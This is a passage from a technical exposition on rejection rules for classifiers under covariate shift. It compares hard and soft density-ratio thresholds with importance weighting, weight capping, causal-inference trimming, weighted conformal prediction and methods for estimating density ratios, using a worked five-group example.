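Raising k increases ke at the rate e and reduces cD_k at the rate c × P(r(x) > k), where P(r(x) > k) is the probability that a training input has a ratio above k. The worst-case cost, cD_k + ke, therefore falls as k rises while this probability is above e/c, and the best k is where the probability drops below e/c. With c = 0.1 and e = 0.005, e/c is 0.05. The probability is 0.10 just before k = 2 and 0.01 from k = 2 onwards, so the best threshold is 2. The worst-case cost is then 0.1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.030.

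To see why no rule can achieve a loss below 0.030, suppose the classifier errs on 10% of the inputs in each of three regions, namely group E, group D and a fixed four ninths of group C, and nowhere else. Its error under P is 0.1 × (0 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.005, as required. Rejecting an input in these regions incurs a loss of 0.1, the same as the average loss from answering it. The regions make up 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.30 of the test distribution, so any rule that cannot distinguish the mistakes from the inputs around them has a loss of at least 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030.

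These are the same inputs that the most powerful test, discussed earlier, rejects when it may reject 5% of P. In general, if e is at most c, the lowest worst-case cost is c times the power of the best test with a training rejection rate of e/c. If e is greater than c, the best policy is to reject everything, at a cost of c.

The next table compares the soft rule with several hard rules at c = 0.1. The worst case allows any classifier with an error of 0.005 under P, while the last column uses the error rates from the original example.

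| Rule | Test rejection rate | Worst-case test error | Worst-case cost | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.0707 |
| Reject E | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.0307 |
| Reject D and E | 0.22 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.0259 |
| Soft rule, k = 2 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.0267 |
| Reject C, D and E | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.0421 |

Rejecting all of groups D and E gives a worst-case loss of 0.032, which occurs when all of the classifier's mistakes are in group C. The soft rule also accepts a sixth of group D. This reduces the loss from rejections by 0.002 without increasing the worst-case loss from errors, because the accepted sixth is only twice as probable at test time as all of group D was in training, and group C is also twice as probable at test time as in training.

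With the error rates of the original example, the hard rule's average loss is 0.0008 lower than the soft rule's, because answering an input from group D gives an average loss of 0.14, while rejecting it gives a loss of 0.1. The soft rule is better for an operator who knows only e, but the gain is small in this example. Rejecting the wrong groups increases the loss far more than picking the worse of the two rules.

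Choosing the best threshold also does not require precise values of c and e. In the example, k = 2 is optimal whenever e/c is between 0.01 and 0.10. With e = 0.005, this covers every c from 0.05 to 0.5, and with c = 0.1, it covers every e from 0.001 to 0.01. If c stays at 0.1, a more accurate classifier (e below 0.001) raises the best threshold to 12, and the system rejects only group E. A less accurate one (e between 0.01 and 0.04) lowers it to 1, and the system rejects half of group C, eleven twelfths of group D and all of group E.

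## How the rule relates to importance weighting

Most work on covariate shift uses the density ratio as an importance weight, multiplying the loss on each training example by the ratio at that example so that an average over training data estimates an average over test data. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, credit the method to Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. A system that corrects for the shift by weighting can still answer every input, so weighting is the obvious alternative to rejection. But weighting works badly on the inputs with the highest ratios, which are the ones that the hard rule rejects.

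### The identity and the group it misses

Let L(x) be the classifier's average loss on input x. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, L(x) is the error rate on x. Under covariate shift, L(x) is the same in training and at test time.

1. Wherever P(x) is positive, Q(x) = P(x)r(x), by the definition of the ratio.
2. Multiplying both sides by L(x) and adding up over these inputs gives Σ Q(x)L(x) = Σ P(x)r(x)L(x).
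3. If P is positive wherever Q is, the left side includes every test input, so it is the average loss under Q. The right side is the average, under P, of the ratio times the loss.

Anyone who knows the ratios can estimate the right side from labelled training examples alone by averaging r(x) times the loss over them. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, note that this estimate is unbiased. The next table applies the identity to the five groups.

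| Group | P | Ratio r | P × r | P × r² | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0015 |
| C | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.0018 |
| D | 0.01 | 12 | 0.12 | 1.44 | 0.0168 |
| E | 0 | infinite | none | none | none |
| Total | 1 | | 0.90 | 2.25 | 0.0207 |

The weighted error is 0.0207, but the test error is 0.0707. The missing 0.05 comes from group E, which has no training examples to weight. Weighting therefore covers only 90% of the test inputs, and more training data would not change that.

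The gap is visible in the average weight but not in the weighted error. The average weight should be 1, and here it is 0.90, the share of the test distribution that the training data can represent. Many procedures divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights, which changes the estimate to 0.0207/0.90 = 0.023. This is the correct error rate on groups A to D, but the normalised weights average 1 by construction, so their average no longer reveals the gap.

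The literature usually excludes group E by assumption. Sugiyama and colleagues require the training density to be positive everywhere, and *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, 2024) assumes an upper bound on the ratio. Rejecting group E makes both assumptions true. The weighted average then gives the correct test error, exactly 0.0207, although it was wrong for the original system.

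### Effective sample size

Group D has only about ten training examples in a sample of 1,000, and each has a weight of twelve. The usual measure of the damage from such uneven weights is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) call it a popular heuristic in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*.

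If the losses are independent and all have variance v, their weighted average has variance v times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. A plain average of m losses has variance v/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size. Dividing this by the number of training examples n gives the relative effective sample size, which for large n is the squared mean weight divided by the mean squared weight.

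In the example, the ratio of effective to actual sample size is 0.90²/2.25 = 0.36, so 1,000 training examples are equivalent to about 360 labelled test inputs from groups A to D. Group D is 1% of the training data but contributes 1.44 of the mean squared weight of 2.25. Rejecting E alone leaves the ratio at 0.36, because E contributes nothing to either sum. Rejecting D as well removes ten of the 1,000 training examples and raises the ratio to 0.78²/0.81, or about 0.75, which roughly doubles the effective sample size.

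The heuristic is too optimistic here because the losses do not all have the same variance. Most of the weighted error comes from group D, where the weights are largest. With 1,000 training examples, the weighted error has a mean of 0.0207 and a standard deviation of 0.0144. A sample of 1,000 labelled test inputs would estimate the same quantity with a standard deviation of 0.0045, so the training examples are only as precise as about 98 labelled test inputs. One in four training samples of this size contains no mistakes from group D, and the estimate is then around 0.004. Each mistake from group D adds 0.012.

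Once the rule rejects D and E, the quantity to estimate is 0.0039, and the standard deviation of the estimate falls to 0.0023. The 1,000 training examples now give about as precise an estimate as 720 labelled test inputs would, which is close to the number the heuristic gives.

### The learning bound

Cortes and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let M be the largest weight, V the mean squared weight and n the number of labelled training examples. For a fixed classifier with a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

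test error ≤ weighted training error + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2V log(1/δ)/n).

In the paper, P is the test distribution and Q is the training distribution. The proof applies Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent terms can be from its mean, given the variance and maximum size of a term. The variance of a weighted loss is at most V because the loss is at most 1. If the learner chooses from a finite class of functions, the bound holds with the logarithm of the number of functions added to log(1/δ).

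A simpler bound that uses only M is much weaker. For groups A to D, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it allows the test error to exceed the weighted training error by up to 0.515. The bound with V reduces this margin to 0.140, of which 0.116 comes from the term with V and 0.024 from the term with M. Rejecting group D lowers M from 12 to 2 and V from 2.25 to 0.81, which reduces the margin further to 0.074.

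That is still large for a system with a test error of 0.0039. The bound uses V as the variance, which would be about right for a classifier that got every input wrong. With the actual variance of the weighted loss, 0.0054, Bernstein's inequality gives a margin of 0.0097. But the operator does not know this variance and would have to estimate it too.

A better proof could not remove the dependence on V. Cortes and colleagues also show that if the class contains a function that is always wrong, and V is large enough relative to M²/n, then with at least some fixed probability the largest gap between weighted training error and test error in the class is at least √((V − 1)/(4n)).

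The weights can be unbounded even if V is finite. This happens, for example, when P and Q are normal distributions with equal standard deviations and different means. Cortes and colleagues prove a bound for such cases, with a margin that shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). For normal distributions in general, V is finite only if the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the test standard deviation.

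They tested both sides of that limit with mixtures of two normal distributions in the plane. The correct label was positive inside a circle around the origin, and the learner could choose only among straight lines touching the circle. When the training standard deviation was 0.75 times the test standard deviation, the weighted learner's error fell quickly as the sample grew. When it was 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples.

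Cortes and colleagues also describe a seemingly easy one-dimensional case in which P and Q are both centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in training and 10 at test time. The training data cover the middle of the test distribution, but a sample from P also contains a few points far from the centre, with weights so large that they determine which function the learner picks. The hard rule with k = 10 rejects every point more than about 3.05 from zero, which is 0.2% of training inputs and 76% of test inputs. Weighting would have to use that 0.2% of the training data to draw conclusions about 76% of the test distribution.

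### Adding a model of the losses

Some recent estimators combine the weights with a second model that predicts the loss on each input. They average the predicted loss over unlabelled test inputs, then add the weighted average of the actual loss minus the predicted loss over the training examples. Kato and colleagues use this construction to fit regression models. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) builds on it to estimate how often a model gives true and false positives in a population with no reliable labels.

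The combined estimate is attractive because its error depends on the product of the mistakes in the weights and the predictions. Suppose that in group D the operator uses a weight of 10 instead of 12 and a predicted error rate of 10% instead of 14%. The operator would estimate D's contribution to the test error as 0.0140 from the weights alone and 0.0120 from the predictions alone. The combined estimate is 0.0120 + 0.01 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.0160, and the true value is 0.0168. The remaining error is 0.01 × 2 × 0.04 = 0.0008, the product of the group's probability under P and the two mistakes.

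The second part of the estimate is empty for group E. If the model predicts an error rate of 5% there, E contributes 0.005 instead of 0.05, and no training example can correct this contribution. Shi and colleagues, like Kato and colleagues, assume that the density ratios are bounded.

### When weights change what a learner learns

So far the weights have only evaluated a classifier. A learner can also train on them, by choosing the function with the lowest weighted training error. Whether this helps depends on the class of functions. Kato and colleagues explain, following Shimodaira, that if a regression model is correctly specified, meaning that its class contains the true relationship, then ordinary training already finds the best function for the test distribution as the sample grows. Feng and Tian quote a 2024 paper by Ge and colleagues to the same effect: "MLE is all you need for well-specified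 covariate shift." (MLE is maximum likelihood estimation, the standard unweighted method.)

A learner flexible enough to fit every training label also gains little from importance weights, because its weighted training error is zero whatever the weights are. The case for rejection doesn't depend on the class of functions in this way.

Sugiyama and colleagues report the objection that this makes weighting unnecessary, since one could always use a richer class. They reply that a very rich class gives highly variable results, so in practice one has to use one that is rich enough but not too rich. Choosing that class usually involves cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out training data. Covariate shift biases those tests unless they are weighted too.

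Weights matter when no function the learner can choose is good everywhere. Suppose the only choices are the classifier in the example and an "even" classifier that errs on 1% of the inputs in each of groups A to D. Both err on half of group E. Ordinary training selects the original classifier because its error under P is 0.0050, compared with 0.0100 for the even one. At test time, however, errors on groups A to D contribute 0.0090 to the even classifier's total error and 0.0207 to the original's, and a weighted learner with enough data would choose the even classifier. With only 1,000 training examples, the weighted learner would still often choose the original, because in one in four such samples the original makes no mistakes on the examples from group D.

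If the system rejects groups D and E, the original classifier is again the better choice, with a test error of 0.0039 against 0.0078, because its weakness on group D no longer matters. So what the system rejects can change which classifier it should use on everything else.

### Capped weights, flattened weights and rejection

Large weights are often capped by replacing each weight r(x) with the smaller of r(x) and some limit k. Capping reduces the variance but introduces a bias, because inputs whose weights exceed k count for too little. In the example, a cap of 2 raises the relative effective sample size from 0.36 to 0.75, about as much as rejecting group D does. It also lowers the estimated test error from 0.0207 to 0.0067.

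For a loss between 0 and 1, the capped estimate is at most the excess mass D_k below the true test error. This is because the average capped weight is the sum of the smaller of Q(x) and kP(x) over all inputs, which equals 1 − D_k. In the example, the average weight with a cap of 2 is 0.80, so D_2 is 0.20. The actual shortfall is 0.0707 − 0.0067 = 0.064, most of it from group E.

The capped estimate, 0.0067, is exactly the test error of a different system, one that uses the soft rule with k = 2. Under that rule, the probability that x is drawn at test time and accepted is the smaller of Q(x) and kP(x), which is P(x) times the capped weight. Similarly, setting every weight above k to zero gives the test error of the hard rule. Capping and rejecting use the same arithmetic, but a system that only caps its weights still answers all of group D, and the reported error leaves out most of the mistakes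 it makes there.

Other methods flatten the weights. One is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which shrinks the large ones most. With a power of one half, group D's weight falls from 12 to about 3.5. Cortes and colleagues sort the training examples by weight, divide them into quantiles, and give each example the average weight of its quantile. The result ranges from no weighting, with a single quantile, to full weighting, with one example per quantile. If groups C and D share a quantile in the five-group example, both receive a weight of 3, the relative effective sample size rises to 0.60, and the estimated error is 0.0090. The average weight is still 0.90, so it does not show this bias.

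The next table shows how the two classifiers would rank under each choice, given enough data. The counts leave out group E, where the two are equally bad.

| Treatment of the weights | Original classifier | Even classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |
| Full weights | 0.0207 | 0.0090 |
| Weights capped at 2 | 0.0067 | 0.0080 |
| C and D share a weight of 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| Weights above 2 set to zero | 0.0039 | 0.0078 |

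Capping leads the learner back to the original classifier, which is the right choice only if the system rejects most of group D rather than answering it. In experiments by Cortes and colleagues, with a training spread of 0.75 times the test spread, quantile averaging led to faster learning than full weights. Capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made performance worse. They expect capping to help less when the large weights reflect the true ratio than when they result from errors in estimating it.

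### When to use which

Weighting is the better tool when the system must answer every input and every part of the test distribution has a reasonable number of training examples. Whether a part has enough examples depends on n as well as on the ratio. With a million labelled examples, group D would have about 10,000, and the weighted estimate of 0.0207 would have a standard deviation of less than 0.0005. Weighting could then be used to measure or reduce the error despite the ratio of 12.

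If the classifier still errs on 14% of group D after training on those 10,000 examples, the operator has to decide whether answering is worth the risk of error, as in Chow's policy. The extra data let the operator decide using a known error rate instead of a worst-case assumption. For group E, rejection is the only one of these methods that gives any protection.

With a moderate amount of data, it makes sense to do both:

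1. Choose a threshold k and reject every input with a ratio above it.
2. Drop the training examples that the rule would reject, and weight the others by their ratios.
3. Train on the weighted examples, and use the same weights on separate labelled examples to estimate the test error.

The weights of accepted inputs are all at most k. Their mean square is also at most k, because it equals the sum of Q(x)r(x) over accepted inputs. The bound of Cortes and colleagues then has a margin of at most 2k log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2k log(1/δ)/n), whatever P and Q are. Lowering the threshold reduces both terms but leads to more rejections.

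Weighting also improves on the hard rule's error guarantee, because it multiplies each observed mistake by its own ratio instead of by k. With k = 2 in the example, the weighted estimate averages 0.0039, which is the true value, while the guarantee is 0.010. However, the estimate applies only to the current Q, so an operator who expects an attacker to change Q still needs the guarantee.

### Trimming in causal inference

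Economists and medical researchers face a similar problem when they compare treated and untreated people. If some kinds of people almost always receive the treatment, there are few untreated people to compare them with. The propensity score π(x) is the probability that a person with characteristics x receives the treatment. *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009) replaces the informal practice of discarding extreme cases with a rule that minimises variance. The earlier working paper *Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006) recommends, as a simple approximation, dropping everyone whose estimated propensity score is outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

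To express this as a density ratio, let P be the distribution of characteristics among untreated people and Q the distribution among treated people. By Bayes' rule, the odds of treatment, π(x)/(1 − π(x)), equal r(x) times the number of treated people divided by the number of untreated people. If the two groups are the same size, a propensity score of 0.9 corresponds to a ratio of 9, and a score of 0.1 to a ratio of 1/9. If only 20% of people receive the treatment, the same scores correspond to ratios of 36 and 4/9.

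With groups of equal size, the propensity scores of groups A to E would be 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.92 and 1. The 0.1 rule would discard D and E, just as the hard rule does with k = 9. Unlike the hard rule, trimming also discards inputs with very low ratios, because estimating a treatment effect requires enough treated and untreated people to compare. Inputs that were common in training and are rare at test time pose no such problem for a classifier.

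The value 0.1 comes from a tradeoff between variance and sample size. Among N people with the same propensity score π, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to 1/(Nπ(1 − π)). The factor 1/(π(1 − π)) is 4 when π is 0.5 and about 11 when π is 0.1. Discarding people with scores near 0 or 1 lowers the average factor but also lowers N. Keeping a few more people reduces the overall variance only if their factor is less than twice the average among those already kept. If propensity scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this condition puts the best cut-offs at almost exactly 0.1 and 0.9.

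Trimming can greatly reduce variance. Crump and colleagues apply their method to a dataset on a labour-market programme in which most of the untreated people differ greatly from the treated. The variance-minimising rule drops 2,363 of 2,675 people and, by their calculations, reduces the variance by a factor of 160,000. A fairer comparison is with a weighted estimate of the effect on treated people only, the effect most researchers have wanted from these data. The trimmed estimate has 40% of that estimate's variance.

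The title *Moving the Goalposts* refers to the change in what is estimated, which is now the average effect among the 312 people who remain instead of the average effect in the original population. Crump and colleagues defend this change because it increases internal validity (how reliable the conclusion is for the people studied), though it reduces external validity (how far the conclusion applies to others). They also point out that their rule selects people without looking at outcomes, using only their characteristics and treatment, so it does not introduce deliberate bias. Both points also hold for a density-ratio rule, which selects inputs without looking at their labels and has an error rate that describes only the accepted set.

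The working paper also has a counterpart to the soft rule. It weights the effect for people with characteristics x by π(x)(1 − π(x)), instead of keeping or dropping each person. Under certain conditions, this weighted average effect can be estimated more precisely than any other. The weight falls gradually to zero as π(x) approaches 0 or 1.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each input a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted miscoverage. The standard method uses n labelled calibration examples held out from training. It scores each one by how badly its label fits the model's prediction, then sets a threshold so that about a fraction 1 − α of the scores are at or below it. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below that threshold.

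Covariate shift breaks the guarantee because the calibration scores come from P. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with two groups. Most training inputs come from the group with lower scores, so the limit is too low for the test inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee with importance weights. Let W be the sum of the ratios of the n calibration examples. For a new input x, each calibration example gets a weight equal to its ratio divided by W + r(x). The new input gets the remaining weight, r(x)/(W + r(x)), and the method treats its unknown score as infinite.

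This implies a rejection threshold, although the method has no explicit step for rejecting anything.

1. The limit is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α.
2. The calibration examples have a total weight of W/(W + r(x)). If this is less than 1 − α, no finite score is enough, the limit is infinite, and the set contains every possible label.
3. This happens exactly when r(x)/(W + r(x)) is greater than α, which is the same as r(x) > αW/(1 − α).

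A set of all possible labels gives the user no information, so it amounts to a rejection. If the training data cover the whole test distribution, the weights average 1, W is close to n, and the threshold is about αn/(1 − α). With α = 0.05 and n = 1,000 calibration examples, the threshold is about 53.

In the five-group example the average weight is 0.90. With α = 0.1 and 100 calibration examples, W is about 90 and the threshold is about 10, so inputs from groups D and E receive every label. The threshold depends on the calibration sample. If the sample contains two inputs from group D, the threshold is typically about 11.2, and inputs from D still receive every label. If it contains three, the threshold is about 12.5, and inputs from D receive informative sets. Inputs from group E always receive every label.

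Unlike a fixed k, this threshold grows in proportion to n. The fixed threshold protects against a classifier that makes its mistakes wherever Q has grown most, and more calibration data do not remove that possibility. The conformal method measures the model's performance on labelled examples, so it can accept higher ratios as the examples accumulate. Its guarantee is weaker in one respect, because the probability 1 − α is an average over inputs and uninformative sets count as successes. With 100 examples and α = 0.1, the guarantee allows miscoverage on up to 9% of all test inputs, since group E is always covered and the guarantee applies separately to A to D. If D always receives every label, all of that 9% could fall on groups A to C, giving them a miscoverage rate of 11.5%.

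Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. In each of 5,000 trials, they resampled the test data to create covariate shift. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted test values on average. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ratios. Coverage varied more from trial to trial than without a shift. It varied about as much as it did for an unweighted method with only as many calibration examples as the effective sample size, so the effective sample size heuristic worked well in this experiment.

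One of their estimators, a random forest, sometimes assigned an infinite ratio, so they capped its output to avoid numerical problems. Without the cap, an input with an infinite ratio would have received the set of all possible values, but with the cap it may receive a smaller set.

### Guarantees for one calibration sample

The guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues averages over all the calibration samples an operator might have drawn. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) instead bounds the miscoverage for the one sample the operator has. The method aims above the required coverage by a margin that depends on the sample size and the weights. If this margin is α or more, every input receives every label.

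Earlier bounds divided the calibration size by the largest ratio. Pournaderi shows that, apart from smaller terms, one can divide it by the average ratio over the fraction α of the test distribution where the ratio is highest. In the paper's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data and 1% of the test population, and its ratio is about 21. With α = 0.05, the subgroup makes up a fifth of that fraction, and the average ratio there is 5.2. A calibration set of 1,000 therefore counts as about 190 examples instead of 48.

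The improvement disappears when the high-ratio group's share of the accepted test inputs is larger than α. In the five-group example with E rejected, group D makes up 13% of the accepted test inputs, and its ratio, recomputed for those inputs, is 12/0.90, or 13.3. With α = 0.05, a calibration set of 1,000 counts as only 75. Rejecting D as well leaves group C with the highest ratio, 2/0.78 or about 2.6, and the same set counts as 390.

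Pournaderi also compares methods that cap the weights. Wang and Goel's method offsets the cap by raising the target coverage, with a correction equal to one minus the average capped weight. For the five groups this correction is D_k, which is at least 0.10 for any cap because of group E, so it would use up the entire allowance of a method with α = 0.1. If the system rejects E first and rescales the weights to average 1 on the remaining groups, a cap of 13.4 requires no correction.

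## Estimating the ratio from samples

The rules so far require knowing P and Q. In practice, an operator has only samples of inputs from training and use, and must estimate the density ratio from them. If each input were labeled with its group, as in the five-group example, the operator could do this by counting. About 10 of 1,000 training inputs and about 120 of 1,000 test inputs fall in group D, so the estimated ratio is about 12. But the training count could easily be 7 or 13. With k = 10, the hard rule would wrongly accept group D in roughly a quarter of such samples, while with k = 5 it would almost never do so.

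Counting occurrences doesn't work for photographs or documents because hardly any appear twice, so an estimator has to generalise from each input to similar ones.

### From a distinguisher to a ratio

The most common method trains a distinguisher to tell test inputs from training inputs, and the only labels it needs are which collection each input came from. For a pool of n training inputs and m test inputs, let s(x) be the probability that an input drawn from the pool is a test input, given that its value is x.

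1. On average, the pool contains nP(x) copies of x from training and mQ(x) copies from the test period.
2. By Bayes' rule, s(x) = mQ(x)/(mQ(x) + nP(x)).
3. Dividing s(x) by 1 − s(x) gives (m/n) × r(x).
4. Therefore r(x) = (n/m) × s(x)/(1 − s(x)).

The factor n/m corrects for the sample sizes. The hard rule rejects x when s(x) exceeds km/(km + n). For k = 10 and samples of equal size, this cut-off is 10/11, or about 0.909. With ten times as many training inputs as test inputs, it falls to one half, and an operator who kept 10/11 would in effect be using k = 100. With samples of equal size, a cut-off of one half corresponds to k = 1, which rejects 40% of the test inputs in the example.

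A classifier trained to minimise cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, would return exactly s(x) if it had unlimited data and could represent any function. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) gives this result for samples of equal size and lists checks for real classifiers, which only approximate it. One check is calibration, which means that about 90% of inputs with a score of 0.9 should be test inputs. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns that ratios from classifiers can be sensitive to poor calibration. Near the cut-off for k = 10, an error of one percentage point in the score moves the estimated ratio from 10 to about 8.9 or 11.4. Near a score of 0.99, the same error can reduce the ratio from 99 to 49.

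A flexible distinguisher can also memorise its training examples and give every test input among them a score near 1, so the rule would reject them all. Shi and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data into parts and scoring each input with a distinguisher that was not trained on it. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites numerical evidence that classifier-based ratios can be severely biased when the samples differ in size or the distributions overlap poorly.

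Clipping estimated ratios, a habit from importance weighting, stabilises an average but can disable a rejection rule. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), which detects anomalies with weighted conformal methods, estimates ratios with a classifier such as a random forest and then clips them to the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. If an operator took the percentiles over training inputs in the five-group example, the upper limit would be 2. Groups D and E would then have an estimated ratio of 2, and a threshold of 2 or more would reject nothing.

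### Fitting the ratio directly

One could also estimate P and Q separately and divide. Sugiyama and colleagues advise against this because densities are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions, and *Machine Failure Detection Based on Projected Quantum Models* (2026) adds that the errors of the two estimates accumulate. The ratio may also be simpler than either density. For example, if two collections of photographs differ only in brightness, their ratio depends on brightness alone, though each density describes everything that photographs can show. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (2025) gives this as a reason why estimating the ratio directly is popular, but describes which approach is better as an open question.

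Direct methods fit a function w(x) to the ratio. KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure of Sugiyama and colleagues, chooses w so that w(x)P(x) is as close as possible to Q(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Only one part of that divergence depends on w, which leaves this problem:

maximise the average of log w(x) over the test inputs, subject to the average of w(x) over the training inputs being 1.

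Sugiyama and colleagues model the ratio w(x) as a sum of Gaussian kernels with non-negative coefficients. They centre the kernels on test inputs because the ratio tends to be large where test inputs are dense. They hold out some test inputs and choose the kernel width that gives the highest average log w(x) on them. Holding out test inputs requires having many of them, but it does not use up scarce training inputs.

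Least-squares importance fitting minimises the mean squared difference between w and r under P. Expanding the square gives three terms. The one with r² does not depend on w, and the cross term, the sum of P(x)r(x)w(x), equals the sum of Q(x)w(x). Both remaining terms are averages that samples can estimate:

minimise half the average of w(x)² over the training inputs, minus the average of w(x) over the test inputs.

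The unconstrained version, uLSIF, allows negative coefficients and penalizes large ones. It has an exact solution by linear algebra, so it is fast to compute.

Kernel mean matching looks for weights on the training inputs instead of a formula for the ratio. If φ(x) is a long list of features of x, it solves this problem:

choose the weights to minimise the squared distance between the weighted average of φ(x) over the training inputs and its plain average over the test inputs.

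A rejection rule needs the ratio at test inputs, whereas importance weighting needs it only at training inputs. Extending kernel mean matching to new inputs was still an open problem when Sugiyama and colleagues wrote in 2008, and without such an extension its settings could not be tuned by ordinary cross-validation. *Distribution Comparison Through Density Ratio Estimation* (Volker, 2026) documents a software package that implements all three methods with automatic tuning and can predict the ratio at new inputs with kernel mean matching.

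Suppose w can take a separate value in each of the five groups. In groups A to D, least-squares fitting returns the counting estimate, which is the test share divided by the training share. In the example, these values average only 0.90 over the training inputs. KLIEP requires an average of 1, so it returns each value divided by 0.90. In group E, neither method has a finite solution, because no training input lies there and raising w always improves the objective.

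The penalty in uLSIF makes the solution finite. If the penalty is 0.01/2 times the square of each value, the fitted value is the test share divided by the sum of the training share and 0.01. Group E gets 0.10/0.01 = 10 and group D gets 0.12/0.02 = 6, so the hard rule with k = 10 would reject nothing. The groups are still in the right order, and a threshold of 5 would reject D and E.

Such shrinkage is common. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) observes that classical methods typically assume a bounded ratio, either explicitly in their theory or implicitly through a penalty. Sugiyama and colleagues, for example, assume upper and lower bounds on the ratio in their proofs that KLIEP converges. In *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025), a conventional estimator seldom identified which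 variables differed between two distributions when the true ratio was unbounded, even with large samples. A version that gave less weight to extreme inputs identified them reliably.

### A ratio that cannot exceed a limit

The relative density ratio avoids infinite values by comparing Q with a mixture of Q and P:

relative ratio = Q(x)/(αQ(x) + (1 − α)P(x)) = r(x)/(αr(x) + 1 − α).

The operator chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. The relative ratio never exceeds 1/α, because its denominator always includes αQ(x). In group E, the ratio is exactly 1/α. Least-squares fitting now has a finite solution in E even without a penalty, because the test inputs in E also belong to the mixture.

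Thresholding the exact relative ratio can reject the same inputs as thresholding the density ratio r, because the relative ratio increases with r. A threshold of k on r is equivalent to a threshold of k/(αk + 1 − α) on the relative ratio. For example, k = 10 becomes 20/11 with α = 0.5 and 5.26 with α = 0.1. With α = 0.5, the relative ratio is exactly twice the ideal score of a distinguisher trained on equal numbers of training and test samples. The next table gives the values that each method would return with unlimited data.

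| Group | Density ratio | Distinguisher's score, equal samples | Relative ratio, α = 0.1 | uLSIF with the penalty above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| B | 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.97 |
| C | 2 | 0.667 | 1.82 | 1.80 |
| D | 12 | 0.923 | 5.71 | 6 |
| E | infinite | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Cut-off for k = 10 | 10 | 0.909 | 5.26 | none that follows from k alone |

The relative ratio compresses high values, so small estimation errors matter more there. If the relative ratio of group D were estimated at 5.2 instead of 5.71, an error of 9%, the rule would accept the group. A lower α spreads high ratios further apart but brings back some of the instability that the mixture removes.

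### Many dimensions and large differences

The number of samples needed can grow very quickly with the number of dimensions D. For one standard family of smooth ratios, *Is Spectral Self-Supervised Learning a Minimax Optimal Method of Density Ratio Estimation?* (2026) shows that the worst-case error of the best possible estimator shrinks like n^(−2β/(2β + D)), where n is the number of samples and β measures how smooth the ratio is. With β = 2, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data in one dimension and a million times as much in 20 dimensions.

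Holzmann and Meister (2026), in *Local polynomial density ratio estimation*, show that such rates require only the ratio to be smooth. Their estimator works even where the two densities are too irregular to estimate reliably, which supports fitting the ratio directly. The rates still depend on the dimension. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* cites results in which deep networks, under stronger assumptions, may learn at a rate that does not depend on the dimension. An operator cannot easily check whether those assumptions hold for a given collection of images.

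Large differences between P and Q cause a separate problem, which Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann named the "density chasm" in 2020. Samples from one distribution then contain little information about the other, as *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) explains. A distinguisher can separate the two perfectly without determining whether the ratio is a thousand or a billion. One remedy is to insert intermediate distributions and multiply the ratios between neighbours. Ten steps could split a ratio of 1,024 into ten factors of 2, each easy to estimate.

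Recent methods follow a continuous path from one distribution to the other, and their published tests show that earlier methods can have very large errors. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) uses ratios to estimate mutual information, which is an average log ratio. When the true value was 40, an earlier method had a mean squared error of 1,216 and the new one 0.72. However, the test allowed only two evaluations of the network per estimate, which favours a method designed to need few. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) reports that methods with a fixed path become much less accurate on distributions with sharp edges or heavy tails, while its adaptive path keeps errors low.

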